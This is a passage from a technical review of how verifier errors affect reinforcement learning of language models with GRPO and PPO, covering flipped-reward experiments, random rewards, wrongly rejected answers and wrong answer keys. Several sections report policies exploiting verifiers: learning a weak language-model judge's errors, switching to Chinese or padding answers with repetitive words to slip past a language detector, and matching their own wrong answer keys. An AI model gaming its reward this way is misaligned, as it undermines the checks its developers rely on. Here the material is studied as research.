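In training runs described in the next section, Rad and colleagues found that false positives did somewhat more harm than false negatives at a J of 0.3. They linked this to the late-training rates of 1/t² and 1/t, but those rates imply the opposite, since the faster one belongs to a verifier without false negatives. The advantage gap explains the result better. Their starting model got about 87% of the validation problems wrong, and at that failure rate the strict verifier gives the stronger push. The failure rate may vary widely between problems, so this calculation explains the direction of the result better than its size.

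### How a KL penalty changes the endpoint

The "rate, not fate" result, that random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up, applies to training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy stops moving when the reward's pull balances the penalty's pull towards the starting policy. Random errors weaken the reward's pull but not the penalty's, so the policy stops closer to where it started.

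Rad and colleagues show that p then settles at a single value between 0 and 1. The value is below the starting p if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and above it if J is negative. El Mansouri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming instead that each round of training finds the best policy for the current rewards and penalty. They prove that, for positive J, the final accuracy is higher than at the start but lower than with a perfect verifier.

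Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, their balance point is

final log-odds of a right answer = starting log-odds + J/(βσ)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a right answer to the probability of a wrong one. β is the penalty weight, and σ is evaluated at the end of training.

Rad and colleagues' version has an extra factor of p(1 − p) in the reward term because they use an ordinary gradient for the reward but a natural gradient for the penalty. A natural gradient measures steps by how much they change the probabilities. If both terms use the same kind of gradient, the factor cancels and the two results agree, apart from the scaling of β. The direction of the effect is the same in both versions, but El Mansouri and colleagues' formula is safer for estimating its size.

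That size depends heavily on β. If the policy starts at 13% accuracy and β is 1, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 53% with a perfect verifier and about 29% with one whose false positive and false negative rates are both 25%. At the β of 0.04 used in DeepSeekMath, the same noisy verifier would raise the log-odds of a correct answer by at least 25, and the policy would answer the task correctly almost every time. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that noise prevents full recovery however long training lasts. That is true in this idealised setting, but the shortfall is too small to notice when β is small.

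Real policies may lose more than this. The formula penalizes only the shift of probability from wrong answers to right ones, but an actual penalty also applies to changes in wording and style that come with training. Neither derivation shows how large that extra penalty is.

The penalty limits the damage when J is negative because it keeps p from reaching 1, but the policy still ends up worse than it began. On their project page, Rad and colleagues call this a rescue of learning, but they explain more clearly in the paper that the penalty cannot make a misleading verifier useful.

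### When the result stops holding

**Errors must not depend on what the answer says.** The derivation assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. More generally, GRPO favours any kind of answer that the verifier accepts more often than the group's average. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of most wrong ones, but always accepts wrong answers that contain a certain phrase. If 13% of the policy's answers are right and 1% are wrong but contain the phrase, the FPR is about 3% and J is about 0.87.

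The equation would predict steady improvement, and accuracy might well rise at first. But answers containing the phrase pass more often than right answers, so training can eventually favour them. Once they make up about 90% of the wrong answers, J falls below zero. A later section covers errors like this, which the policy can learn to trigger.

When error rates depend on the task, each task has its own J. If a task's answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer, so J on that task is zero or negative, even if the average over the training set is close to 1. El Mansouri and colleagues allow error rates to differ between tasks in their derivation but assume that J is positive on each one.

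Some assumption about the errors is necessary. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Everitt and colleagues that every learning agent can be misled if there is no restriction on how rewards go wrong. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the flips follow fixed probabilities.

The J measured at the start of training determines the outcome only if the error rates stay fixed. If they change, the equation still gives the average direction of the next update, but a policy can improve while J is positive and then get worse after J turns negative.

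A verifier's error rates can change even when the verifier stays the same. Rad and colleagues point out that their training software gives a reward of 0 to any answer that exceeds the length limit. If the policy starts to write longer answers, more answers that would have been correct may exceed it, which would raise the FNR and lower J.

**The policy must sometimes produce a right answer.** If p is exactly 1, the equation gives no change for any value of J. Random false positives can then only shift the policy between wrong answers.

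Tasks that the policy almost never solves come close to this. Suppose it solves a task once in 1,000 attempts and the verifier has an FPR of 2%. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a right answer, while about 15% contain a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The average update still favours right answers, but it would take a great many groups to distinguish that effect from chance variation. Learning on other tasks could raise the solve rate sooner, because a language model uses the same parameters for all tasks. Rad and colleagues' equation omits this effect because it treats each task separately.

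## Experiments with randomly corrupted rewards

Some experiments flip the verifier's verdicts at random during training and measure the policy with the unflipped verifier. Their results look contradictory. Some policies lose only 2 to 4 points when 30% or 40% of verdicts are wrong, others lose as much at 10%, and a few collapse. The results differ partly because the experiments flip verdicts in different ways.

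### Flipping each verdict separately

Rad and colleagues ran the most direct test of the J equation from the previous section. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on 10,239 Python problems and tested it on 594 others. They used GRPO with groups of eight, clipping, and no KL penalty for 1,410 steps (two passes through the problems). They decided at random, separately for each answer, whether to flip the unit tests' verdict.

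The table gives pass@1, the share of test problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. The model started at 12.8%. The last column gives how strongly training initially pushes the model towards right answers relative to the clean run, calculated for groups of eight and assuming the policy has a 13% chance of solving each problem.

| J | FPR | FNR | pass@1 after training | Share of the clean run's gain | Calculated initial push |
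|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | 40% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | 23% | 27% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | 8% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | Fell by 12.6 points | −8% |

When J is zero or more, the calculation ranks the runs correctly and comes fairly close to the share of the gain that each achieved. At a J of 0.3, it correctly predicts a larger gain with the strict verifier than with the lenient one. The measured gain was about 1.8 times as large, which lies between the ratios calculated earlier for groups of eight and for very large groups. However, the difference in pass@1 was only 1.4 points, or about eight of 594 problems, so the exact ratio means little.

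Rad and colleagues attribute this to late-training convergence rates, but those rates suggest the opposite, as the previous section explained. They also apply poorly to a policy that still fails about four in five problems.

The run with a J of −0.1 went much worse than the calculation suggests. The push towards wrong answers should have been about a third as strong as the lenient verifier's push towards right ones, yet the model lost nearly all of its ability. Rad and colleagues raise the length limit mentioned in the previous section as a possible reason. If the policy began to write overlong answers, J would have fallen further.

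The experiment supports the prediction that the sign of J determines the direction of learning. It does not show whether noisy runs eventually catch up, because accuracy was still rising when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on where it would have ended.

El Mansouri and colleagues also flipped verdicts one at a time, on mathematics and code. According to Gupta and Joshi, runs without noise correction lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. These runs lasted a fixed number of epochs and used a KL penalty but no clipping. In a short additional test, restoring clipping raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points.

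### Flipping all the verdicts on a question together

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported much greater tolerance of corrupted rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four answers to each problem per round. When they corrupted the rewards for a problem, they reversed the verdicts on all four answers. They used PPO without a KL penalty. PPO, the older method on which GRPO is based, compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, the critic, instead of with the group's average.

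The model started at about 5% on the MATH-500 benchmark. Its accuracy peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02% when rewards were flipped for 40% of problems, but training collapsed at 50%. Lv and colleagues show only the first 150 steps because they judged that performance had levelled off by then. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also tolerated 40% flips, although it learned noticeably more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B had lower accuracy even with correct rewards, and its accuracy fell to zero with 30% flips. J was 0.4 in that run, so the equation predicts only slower learning, not the collapse that occurred.

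Lv and colleagues chose to flip whole problems because they expected flips of individual answers to do little more than slow convergence. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared the two methods and found the opposite. They trained models on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, each with three unit tests, and evaluated them on 90 others. The table shows the average share of tests passed, with small deductions for badly formatted answers, when 10% of results were flipped. Each cell gives the best score followed by the score at the last checkpoint.

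| What the experiment flips together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 90.0%, 88.4% | 90.5%, 88.4% |
| All results for a whole group of answers | 89.1%, 88.3% | 90.0%, 89.5% |
| One test's results across a whole group | 89.3%, 88.1% | 89.1%, 86.9% |
| All results for one answer | 86.4%, 86.3% | 86.6%, 83.5% |
| One test result for one answer | 85.4%, 85.2% | 87.5%, 86.4% |

Flipping answers or single results separately lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while flipping across the group lowered it by at most 1.4. This pattern held for both models, but most noisy settings had only one or two runs.

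Whole-group flips do so little harm because GRPO compares each reward with its group's average. Plesner and colleagues point out that reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage without changing its size. If 10% of groups are flipped, 90% of updates point the right way and 10% point the opposite way, so the average update is 80% of the clean one. J is also 0.8 when 10% of answers are flipped individually, but the average update then falls below 80% of the clean one on tasks that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves, for the reason given in the previous section.

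Flipping verdicts independently also disturbs groups that should have no effect on training. If all eight rollouts are correct, flipping the whole group's verdicts leaves their rewards equal, so the group still contributes nothing. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, 57% of such groups will contain at least one rejection, and GRPO will push the policy away from a correct answer. These mistaken updates cancel on average but add noise to training. A policy that passes nearly 90% of tests probably produces many groups in which every rollout is correct.

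Plesner and colleagues studied whole-group flips in most detail, using three to six runs of Qwen3-8B per noise level. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0% when up to 20% of groups were flipped. It was 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The interval reflects variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so it doesn't show how the result would carry over to other problems.

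A smaller test used GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and an algorithm related to GRPO. The best score was 60.0% with correct rewards and 60.3% with rewards flipped in 30% of groups. Training with correct rewards had raised the score by only 6 points, and each setting had one run, so a moderate loss would have been hard to see.

Plesner and colleagues' method of flipping rewards can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. When they set the two error rates separately, they used one random draw to decide whether to flip the rewards for all the right answers in a group, and another for all the wrong answers. If only one draw produces an error, all the rewards in the group become equal and the update is zero. If both do, the update reverses. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the chance of each outcome. Rad and colleagues' comparison of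 strict and lenient verifiers depends on making a separate draw for each answer.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller verifier, the score peaked at step 39 and then fell to 65.2% while the verifier's rewards rose. Both verifiers had recall above 90% on the answers they checked, but the smaller one had lower precision. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of precision because each verifier checked a different policy's answers and was used in only one run. The rising rewards and falling score suggest that the policy had learned to exploit the smaller verifier's errors, which is not possible when rewards are flipped at random.

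### Why the results disagree

Plesner and colleagues found small losses from flipped rewards, while Rad and colleagues found larger ones. The best-supported explanation is whether the flips hit individual answers or whole groups, because Plesner and colleagues changed this while keeping the model and task the same. The phrase "good enough" fits their results with whole-group flips better than their results with individual flips. In practice, a verifier's errors fall between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which verifier failures on eight answers to the same task had a correlation of 0.53, although the shared difficulty of the task may account for some of this.

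Training length may also matter. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with separate flips, Qwen3-8B reached its best score at around step 230 to 250 out of about 260, compared with step 209 for the clean run, so it may still have been improving. But when all the results for one answer were flipped together, GLM4-9B peaked at step 59 and then fell by 3 points. This looks like more than a delay, though it was a single run. No experiment here ran long enough to show whether a noisy run would catch up with a clean one.

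A KL penalty can also lower final accuracy, but the previous section showed that the drop is negligible when the penalty's weight is small, so the penalty could explain a large part of El Mansouri and colleagues' worst drops only if its weight was high. Neither Rad and colleagues nor Lv and colleagues used a KL penalty, so it can't explain the drops in their runs.

The evidence for clipping is more direct. When the algorithm reuses a batch for several updates, clipping limits how far one mistaken reward can raise an answer's probability. El Mansouri and colleagues' additional test recovered 6 points, which supports this explanation, but that gain is small next to the largest loss of 30.7 points. Rad and colleagues' noisy runs also fell short with clipping on.

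The choice of model strongly affects the results of both El Mansouri and colleagues and Lv and colleagues. Lv and colleagues conclude that only models with strong reasoning ability tolerate noise. Their algorithm, PPO, may have made Llama's weakness more damaging. If all four answers to a flipped problem are wrong, all four receive a reward of 1. In GRPO, that group would provide no learning signal because its rewards are equal. PPO's critic has no information about which problems were flipped, so it predicts a reward below 1 and the update reinforces all four wrong answers. This would happen often with a model that rarely answers correctly, and there would be little correct signal to offset it.

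Plesner and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation but do not test it properly. With GRPO and 10% of groups flipped, the best score was 65.1%, compared with 65.8% with correct rewards. Even with correct rewards, the score later fell to 50.5%, so Llama can be unstable without added noise. A direct test would repeat the 30% condition with GRPO on the same mathematics problems.

Some results seem to conflict because the experiments used different kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi contrast the results showing tolerance to noise with *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), which trained models on wrong answer keys. A wrong key repeats the same error every time the task appears, whereas the experiments above randomize the errors anew each time. A later section covers wrong keys.

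### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested randomly assigned rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so the equation predicts no improvement on average. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the gain.

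Clipping introduces a bias even when rewards are random. Suppose it blocks further increases once a token's probability has risen by 20% in a round. A token with a probability of 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, after which updates in that round can only lower it. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the limit, which would be 108%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so blocking some of the upward pushes on rare tokens makes the policy favour tokens that were already common. The policy then follows its existing habits more consistently, which raises its accuracy if those habits usually lead to right answers.

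Two of the experiments above show that clipping alone is not enough to make random rewards help much. Rad and colleagues' run with a J of zero used clipping and gained only 0.6 points on Python problems. Lv and colleagues' run with 50% flips used PPO, which normally includes clipping, and collapsed on mathematics. Both runs used general Qwen2.5 models rather than the version specialised for mathematics, so whether random rewards help may depend on how the model already behaves.

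A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning began. Random rewards might then simply make the model more likely to recall an answer it already knows. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B received the first 40% of a MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest word for word, and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B could not do this. The study also notes that the gains from noisy and random rewards on Qwen2.5 did not carry over to Llama or OLMo, another family of open models. In the study's tests on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models couldn't have memorised, correct rewards gave steady improvement and random ones did not.

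The third explanation is that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested this by comparing Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and several kinds of logic puzzle. Random rewards improved both models on two kinds of puzzle that suited their existing abilities, but did not meaningfully help Llama on mathematics or either model on harder puzzles. Correct rewards gave the best results overall.

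Contamination cannot explain all of the gains, because Llama also improved on logic puzzles, which memorised mathematics problems would not help it solve. The arithmetic result counts against the third explanation only if the models were already good at those sums. If the sums were too hard for them, contamination and the third explanation both predict no gain.

The three explanations are compatible. Clipping could push a policy towards responses it already favours, while memorisation or ability determines whether those responses are correct. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributes to the 21.4-point gain, but it does show that a higher MATH-500 score after training is weak evidence that a Qwen2.5 model learned from the verifier's verdicts.

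### Reading noise experiments on Qwen models

*Spurious Rewards* reports that a model gained 21 points from random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, and that correct rewards added another 7.7 points. A model that tolerates a noisy verifier may therefore do so only because its score does not depend much on the verifier. The harm from noise should be compared with the 7.7 points rather than the total gain, because random errors can only weaken the part of the gain that depends on correct verdicts.

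Lv and colleagues' results look less reassuring by a similar measure. In another run, they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases common in reasoning, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21% and later declined as the model wrote answers too long to finish. With correct rewards, accuracy reached 75.85%, so checking answers added 5.64 points to the peak. Flipping the rewards for 40% of problems lowered accuracy by 3.83 points. That loss is about two-thirds of the gain from checking answers, but only about 5% of the full rise from the starting accuracy of 5%.

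The comparison is rough because it uses peak scores and because the phrase reward is not random. Lv and colleagues conclude instead that wrong answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding. Their phrase experiment is consistent with that view, but it also suggests that much of the 67-point rise came from changes in how the model wrote its answers.

Rad and colleagues' results are less exposed to this problem, even though they also used a Qwen model. Their run with a J of zero, which serves as a control, gained only 0.6 points, compared with 8.0 for the clean run, so nearly all of the clean run's improvement depended on informative verdicts.

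Plesner and colleagues' experiments fall in between. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.7% to about 89%, partly because many of its early answers were cut off before they were finished. The experiments never flipped the penalty for badly formatted answers, so the model could learn to produce a complete block of code even with 50% flips. The drop at 40% flips shows that the verdicts still mattered. GLM4-9B responded similarly to whole-group flips, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Qwen.

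Most noise studies use Qwen models, so these controls matter for much of the literature. A result is more convincing if it includes a run with random rewards on the same model and benchmark, test problems the model cannot have seen, and a second model family. Without these controls, a small drop in performance under noise could mean either that the errors did little harm or that the benchmark could not detect the harm.

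## What happens when correct answers are rejected

When a real checker rejects a correct answer, the reason is usually how the answer is written, so a policy may be able to avoid rejection by changing its style. Whether the harm lasts depends largely on whether the policy ever writes an answer that passes.

### What a rejection does to a group

When only one of eight rollouts on a hard task is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.65 if the verifier accepts it. If the verifier rejects it, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

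When other rollouts pass, rejecting a correct answer pushes the policy away from it. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and the verifier rejects one. The three accepted rollouts each get an advantage of about +1.29, while the rejected one gets −0.77, the same as the four wrong ones. The four correct rollouts still average +0.77, compared with +1.00 if all four had passed.

Rejecting correct answers removes the most chances to learn on hard tasks. If a verifier rejects half of all correct answers at random and the policy solves a task 5% of the time, the share of groups of eight answers that provide any learning signal falls from 34% to 18%. At a solve rate of 50%, it falls only from 99% to 90%. The advantage gaps calculated earlier imply that rejections can weaken the average update by a larger proportion on easy tasks than on hard ones, but the policy has little left to learn on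 easy tasks.

Real rejections can do more harm than this, because a checker may reject every correct rollout in a group for the same reason. Wrongful rejections may also be more common on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier working without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter.

### Counting rejected answers in Big-Math

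The most detailed evidence from a real checker comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four answers to each problem in Big-Math, then marked the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. About 226,000 answers had a final result in the required box but failed the check. They had two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, review these answers, and counted a rejection as a mistake only if both models judged the answer correct.

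By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers were right, which is the 38.5% quoted earlier from Gupta and Joshi's review. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one wrong answer. That check could not reveal right answers that the two models had missed, so the true count may be higher. But the standard was generous. For example, 85.71 counted as a match for 600/7, which a designer who wants exact answers would not allow.

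The abstract of *TinyV* describes the 38% as a share of all the model's responses, but the body of the paper shows that it is a share of rejected responses. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of correct answers that were rejected, was much lower. Xu and colleagues give the dataset's size as about 250,000 problems, and the model answered each one four times, for a total of about a million answers. If nearly all of them had a boxed final answer and the checker accepted no wrong ones, it rejected about 10% of correct answers. With the count of 215,608 problems used earlier in this report, the figure is about 12%.

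The checker most often rejected correct answers because the answer or the key contained ordinary words. For example, it could reject "odd" when the key was "Any odd number of participants". The next most common cause was a difference in formatting or notation, such as k < −5 where the key had an interval.

### Training with and without repair

Xu and colleagues then trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 5,000 hard Big-Math problems using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. The checker set the rewards, and language models graded the rollouts again separately. On average, about 20% of all rollouts were correct answers that the checker had rejected, so the FNR, which is the share of correct answers rejected, was higher than 20%.

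Early in training, the checker found no right answer on 50% of tasks, while the language models found none on 35%. So about three in ten of the groups of answers in which the checker found no right answer did contain one. The difference narrowed later in training.

By the end of training, the verifier had rejected at least one correct answer on about half of the tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy was producing more varied answer formats. However, this share is cumulative and can only rise, so it does not show that rejections became more frequent.

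They also prove that false negatives make the policy change less at each step. The proof is not independent evidence that false negatives slow learning, because they assume from the start that a run with false negatives has a lower success rate at every step.

Xu and colleagues ran a more direct test by repairing the rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also called TinyV, to re-mark answers that the rules had rejected. They then compared training with and without it on 5,000 problems known to produce false negatives. The table gives the final accuracy.

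| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with repair | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues built from cases where Prime Verifier rejected a correct answer. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

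The grading complicates the comparison. Prime Verifier graded the other three test sets, so any additional correct answers in forms it rejects would not have counted. Language models graded HardVerify-Math, and TinyV was trained on language models' judgments, so training with it may have taught the policy to write answers that such graders accept. TinyV may also have accepted some wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi note that its FPR is unreported. The runs give good evidence that repair helps on problems the checker handles badly, but only weak evidence of a wider benefit.

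### A controlled test on sums

Egashira and colleagues used decimal sums, which avoid these marking problems. Each sum had three to six numbers to add or subtract and came from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates practice tasks. The researchers set the difficulty so that the policy began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier.

The two main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 sums. No sum appeared twice, so the policy could not memorise answers. A program compared every answer with the true result, then changed some verdicts to introduce the error under study. This let Egashira and colleagues track the oracle reward, the FPR and the FNR on the same rollouts that trained the policy. They used DAPO for the main runs and saw similar patterns with two other algorithms.

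The experiments used random errors of both kinds, systematic false negatives, and systematic false positives. A later section covers the systematic false positives. One format rule rejected correct answers that contained the LaTeX marker for opening a displayed formula, the most common formatting pattern in training without injected errors, and another rejected correct answers that lacked it. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

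| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |

Qwen lost at most 1.5 points under any of these rules. OLMo adapted almost completely to the rule against the marker but ended 8.9 points behind under the rule that required it. Egashira and colleagues explain that the policy first stops using the rejected format and then learns from reliable verdicts. The policy can't avoid random rejections by changing its format, which may be why OLMo did worst when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random.

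### Finding a form that passes

In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer that a language-detection program classified as English. The false negative rate began close to 1 and fell quickly once the policy began producing answers that passed. Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo kept using English but inserted repetitive English words, which caused the detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than under the format rules.

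A model can learn under such a rule because every answer that passes is correct. Suppose that 20% of answers are correct and the detector misses 1% of those. With 256 rollouts per step, the verifier would accept about one answer every two steps. If it accepts only one answer in a group of four, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, which reinforces both its arithmetic and whatever feature let it avoid detection. More answers then pass, which strengthens the training signal.

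As a side effect, the policy learns whatever form the verifier accepts. This can be harmless, as with the policies Gupta and Joshi cite that learned to box their final answers because Math-Verify accepted them more readily. But a switch to Chinese would be a serious fault in a model for English speakers, and the oracle reward would not reveal it because it measures only whether the sum is right.

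When a checker rejects correct answers because of their form, progress can look faster than it is. A policy that already solves a problem can earn more reward by learning the accepted form, without getting better at mathematics. A benchmark that uses the same checker would show the same false improvement.

### When the harm lasts

A policy cannot adapt to a verifier that rejects everything it writes. One Big-Math problem asks whether a stopped clock or a slow one shows the correct time more often. The reference answer is a full sentence, and Prime Verifier rejected the correct answer "stopped". The policy never sees the reference answer, so it would have to happen to produce wording that the verifier can match. Until it does, the verifier rejects all eight responses in every group for that problem, and longer training on it does not help.

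Egashira and colleagues extend this argument to a verifier that rejects every answer in a domain, and conclude that training on that domain can at best reach a plateau. Gupta and Joshi list this plateau among the effects of false negatives, but Egashira and colleagues inferred it by reasoning rather than observing it in a training run. The policy might still improve in the domain through what it learns from other domains.

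Such tasks look too hard for the policy to a developer who sees only the rewards, and filtering out tasks with no accepted answers would remove them from training. According to Xu and colleagues, developers often exclude problems that are hard to verify, and one of their comparisons suggests that this lowers performance. They trained the same two models on 5,000 problems with simple answers from another dataset, DeepScaleR. On HardVerify-Math, these models scored 5.6 and 6.8 points below the ones trained on Big-Math with rules only. However, half of the test questions came from Big-Math, so familiarity with that source may explain part of the difference.

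A verifier can also reject one type of correct solution while accepting another on the same tasks. The policy then tends to abandon the rejected type, even if it was the more reliable one. Xin warns that a single overall FNR doesn't show which correct answers are rejected. An FNR of 6% has little effect if the rejections are spread thinly, but the verifier could also be rejecting every correct answer of one type.

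Even an escapable rule can leave a policy worse off if training stops too soon. Egashira and colleagues classify their format and random false negatives as delays, yet in the worst case OLMo ended 13.5 points behind the clean run. Their runs used a cosine schedule, which normally shrinks the learning rate towards zero by the last step, so a curve that flattens near the end may reflect smaller updates rather than the limit of what the policy could learn. When they repeated the main runs on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model for only 250 steps, the delayed runs ended further behind, which they attribute to the shorter training.

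Generating more answers (rollouts) per task does not necessarily make up for verifier errors. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school-level word problems from GSM8K, injecting false positives and false negatives and varying the number of rollouts. Adding rollouts gave sharply diminishing returns, and the accuracy gap persisted. This does not contradict the theory that random errors only slow learning, because more rollouts per task reduce chance variation without raising J. Testing that theory would require more training steps.

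Mitsuhashi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives. Rad and colleagues found false positives more harmful, but they used Python problems that their model mostly failed. Task difficulty may explain the difference, since by the earlier calculations false negatives become the more harmful error once a policy gets most answers right.

The runs on sums give mixed support for that explanation. OLMo scored 80.0% after training with half of its right answers rejected at random and 87.4% with half of its wrong answers accepted. Qwen did better with right answers rejected (84.1%) than with wrong answers accepted (82.2%), although it too was getting most sums right by the end.

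## Errors that repeat on the same task, such as wrong answer keys and weak tests

Some verifier errors recur on the same task. If the answer key to a problem lists 12 and the right answer is 15, a rule-based checker rejects 15 every time the problem comes up. If no test for a programming task includes an empty list, programs that crash on empty lists can pass every time.

### How these errors differ from random ones

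Suppose a policy answers a problem 80 times over the course of training and gets 40 right. A verifier that rejects 10% of right answers at random rejects about 4 of these, and the rest still reinforce the right answer. If the answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects all 40 and would make the same mistake on further attempts. Yet a training set with 10% wrong keys can have the same average error rate as the random verifier.

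A wrong answer key makes J zero or negative on its task. If the policy gives the right answer half the time and the key's wrong answer 20% of the time, recall is 0, the FPR is 40%, J is −0.4, and GRPO pushes the policy towards the key's wrong answer. If the policy never gives the key's answer, every reward is 0 and the task contributes nothing to training. A weak test suite that accepts all correct programs has a positive J, which falls to 0 only if every wrong program also passes.

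An error tied to one task does limited harm, because what the policy learns from it may not earn rewards on other tasks. If an answer key wrongly lists 12, answering 12 earns a reward on that one problem, whereas an opening phrase that fools a judge can earn a reward on every problem. But if many keys follow the same wrong rounding convention, the policy can learn that convention.

Tasks with correct keys can even help on tasks with wrong ones, since training on both changes the same parameters. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with half of the keys wrong. Early in training, accuracy on the mis-keyed problems rose about as fast as on the others, and later it fell behind. They prove that right answers can gain ground on mis-keyed problems as long as the share of wrong keys stays below

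γG(clean) / (γG(clean) + G(wrong))

The two G terms are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with correct and wrong answer keys, and γ measures how much an update on one problem helps on another. If γ is 0.5 and the advantages are equal, the threshold is one third. If the policy rarely produces the keys' wrong answers, G(wrong) is smaller and the threshold is higher. The proof assumes that the policy is initially more likely to give the right answer than the key's wrong one.

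### Training on wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged earlier claims that wrong answer keys do little harm. One of those claims came from *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on entirely wrong keys came within 5 points of the same model trained on correct keys when both were tested on MATH-500. The wrong keys were answers from the same model that a checker had marked wrong.

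Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these keys and found that 8 were right. For some problems, the original key listed only one of several valid answers. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and used Math-Verify to compare the supposedly wrong keys with those lists. GPT-5 judged the keys that did not match. This process removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems. In a final sample of 100, they found no mistakes in GPT-5's judgments.

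They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong keys using GRPO with groups of 16. Compared with training on correct keys, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, the last two being sets of American competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box, which suggests that any gains from the wrong keys came from learning the format.

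Scores fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose. The average loss across the benchmarks was 1.5 points with 10% of keys wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong. With 50% wrong, the loss on MATH-500 was more than 3 points. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The trend is clear, but the loss at 10% is small for these tests, since one problem is worth 1.7 points on two years of AIME combined.

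Because the wrong keys were the model's own mistakes, it could match them easily. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, and its answers became shorter and less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. With several attempts allowed per problem, the model trained on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points lower than it had before training.

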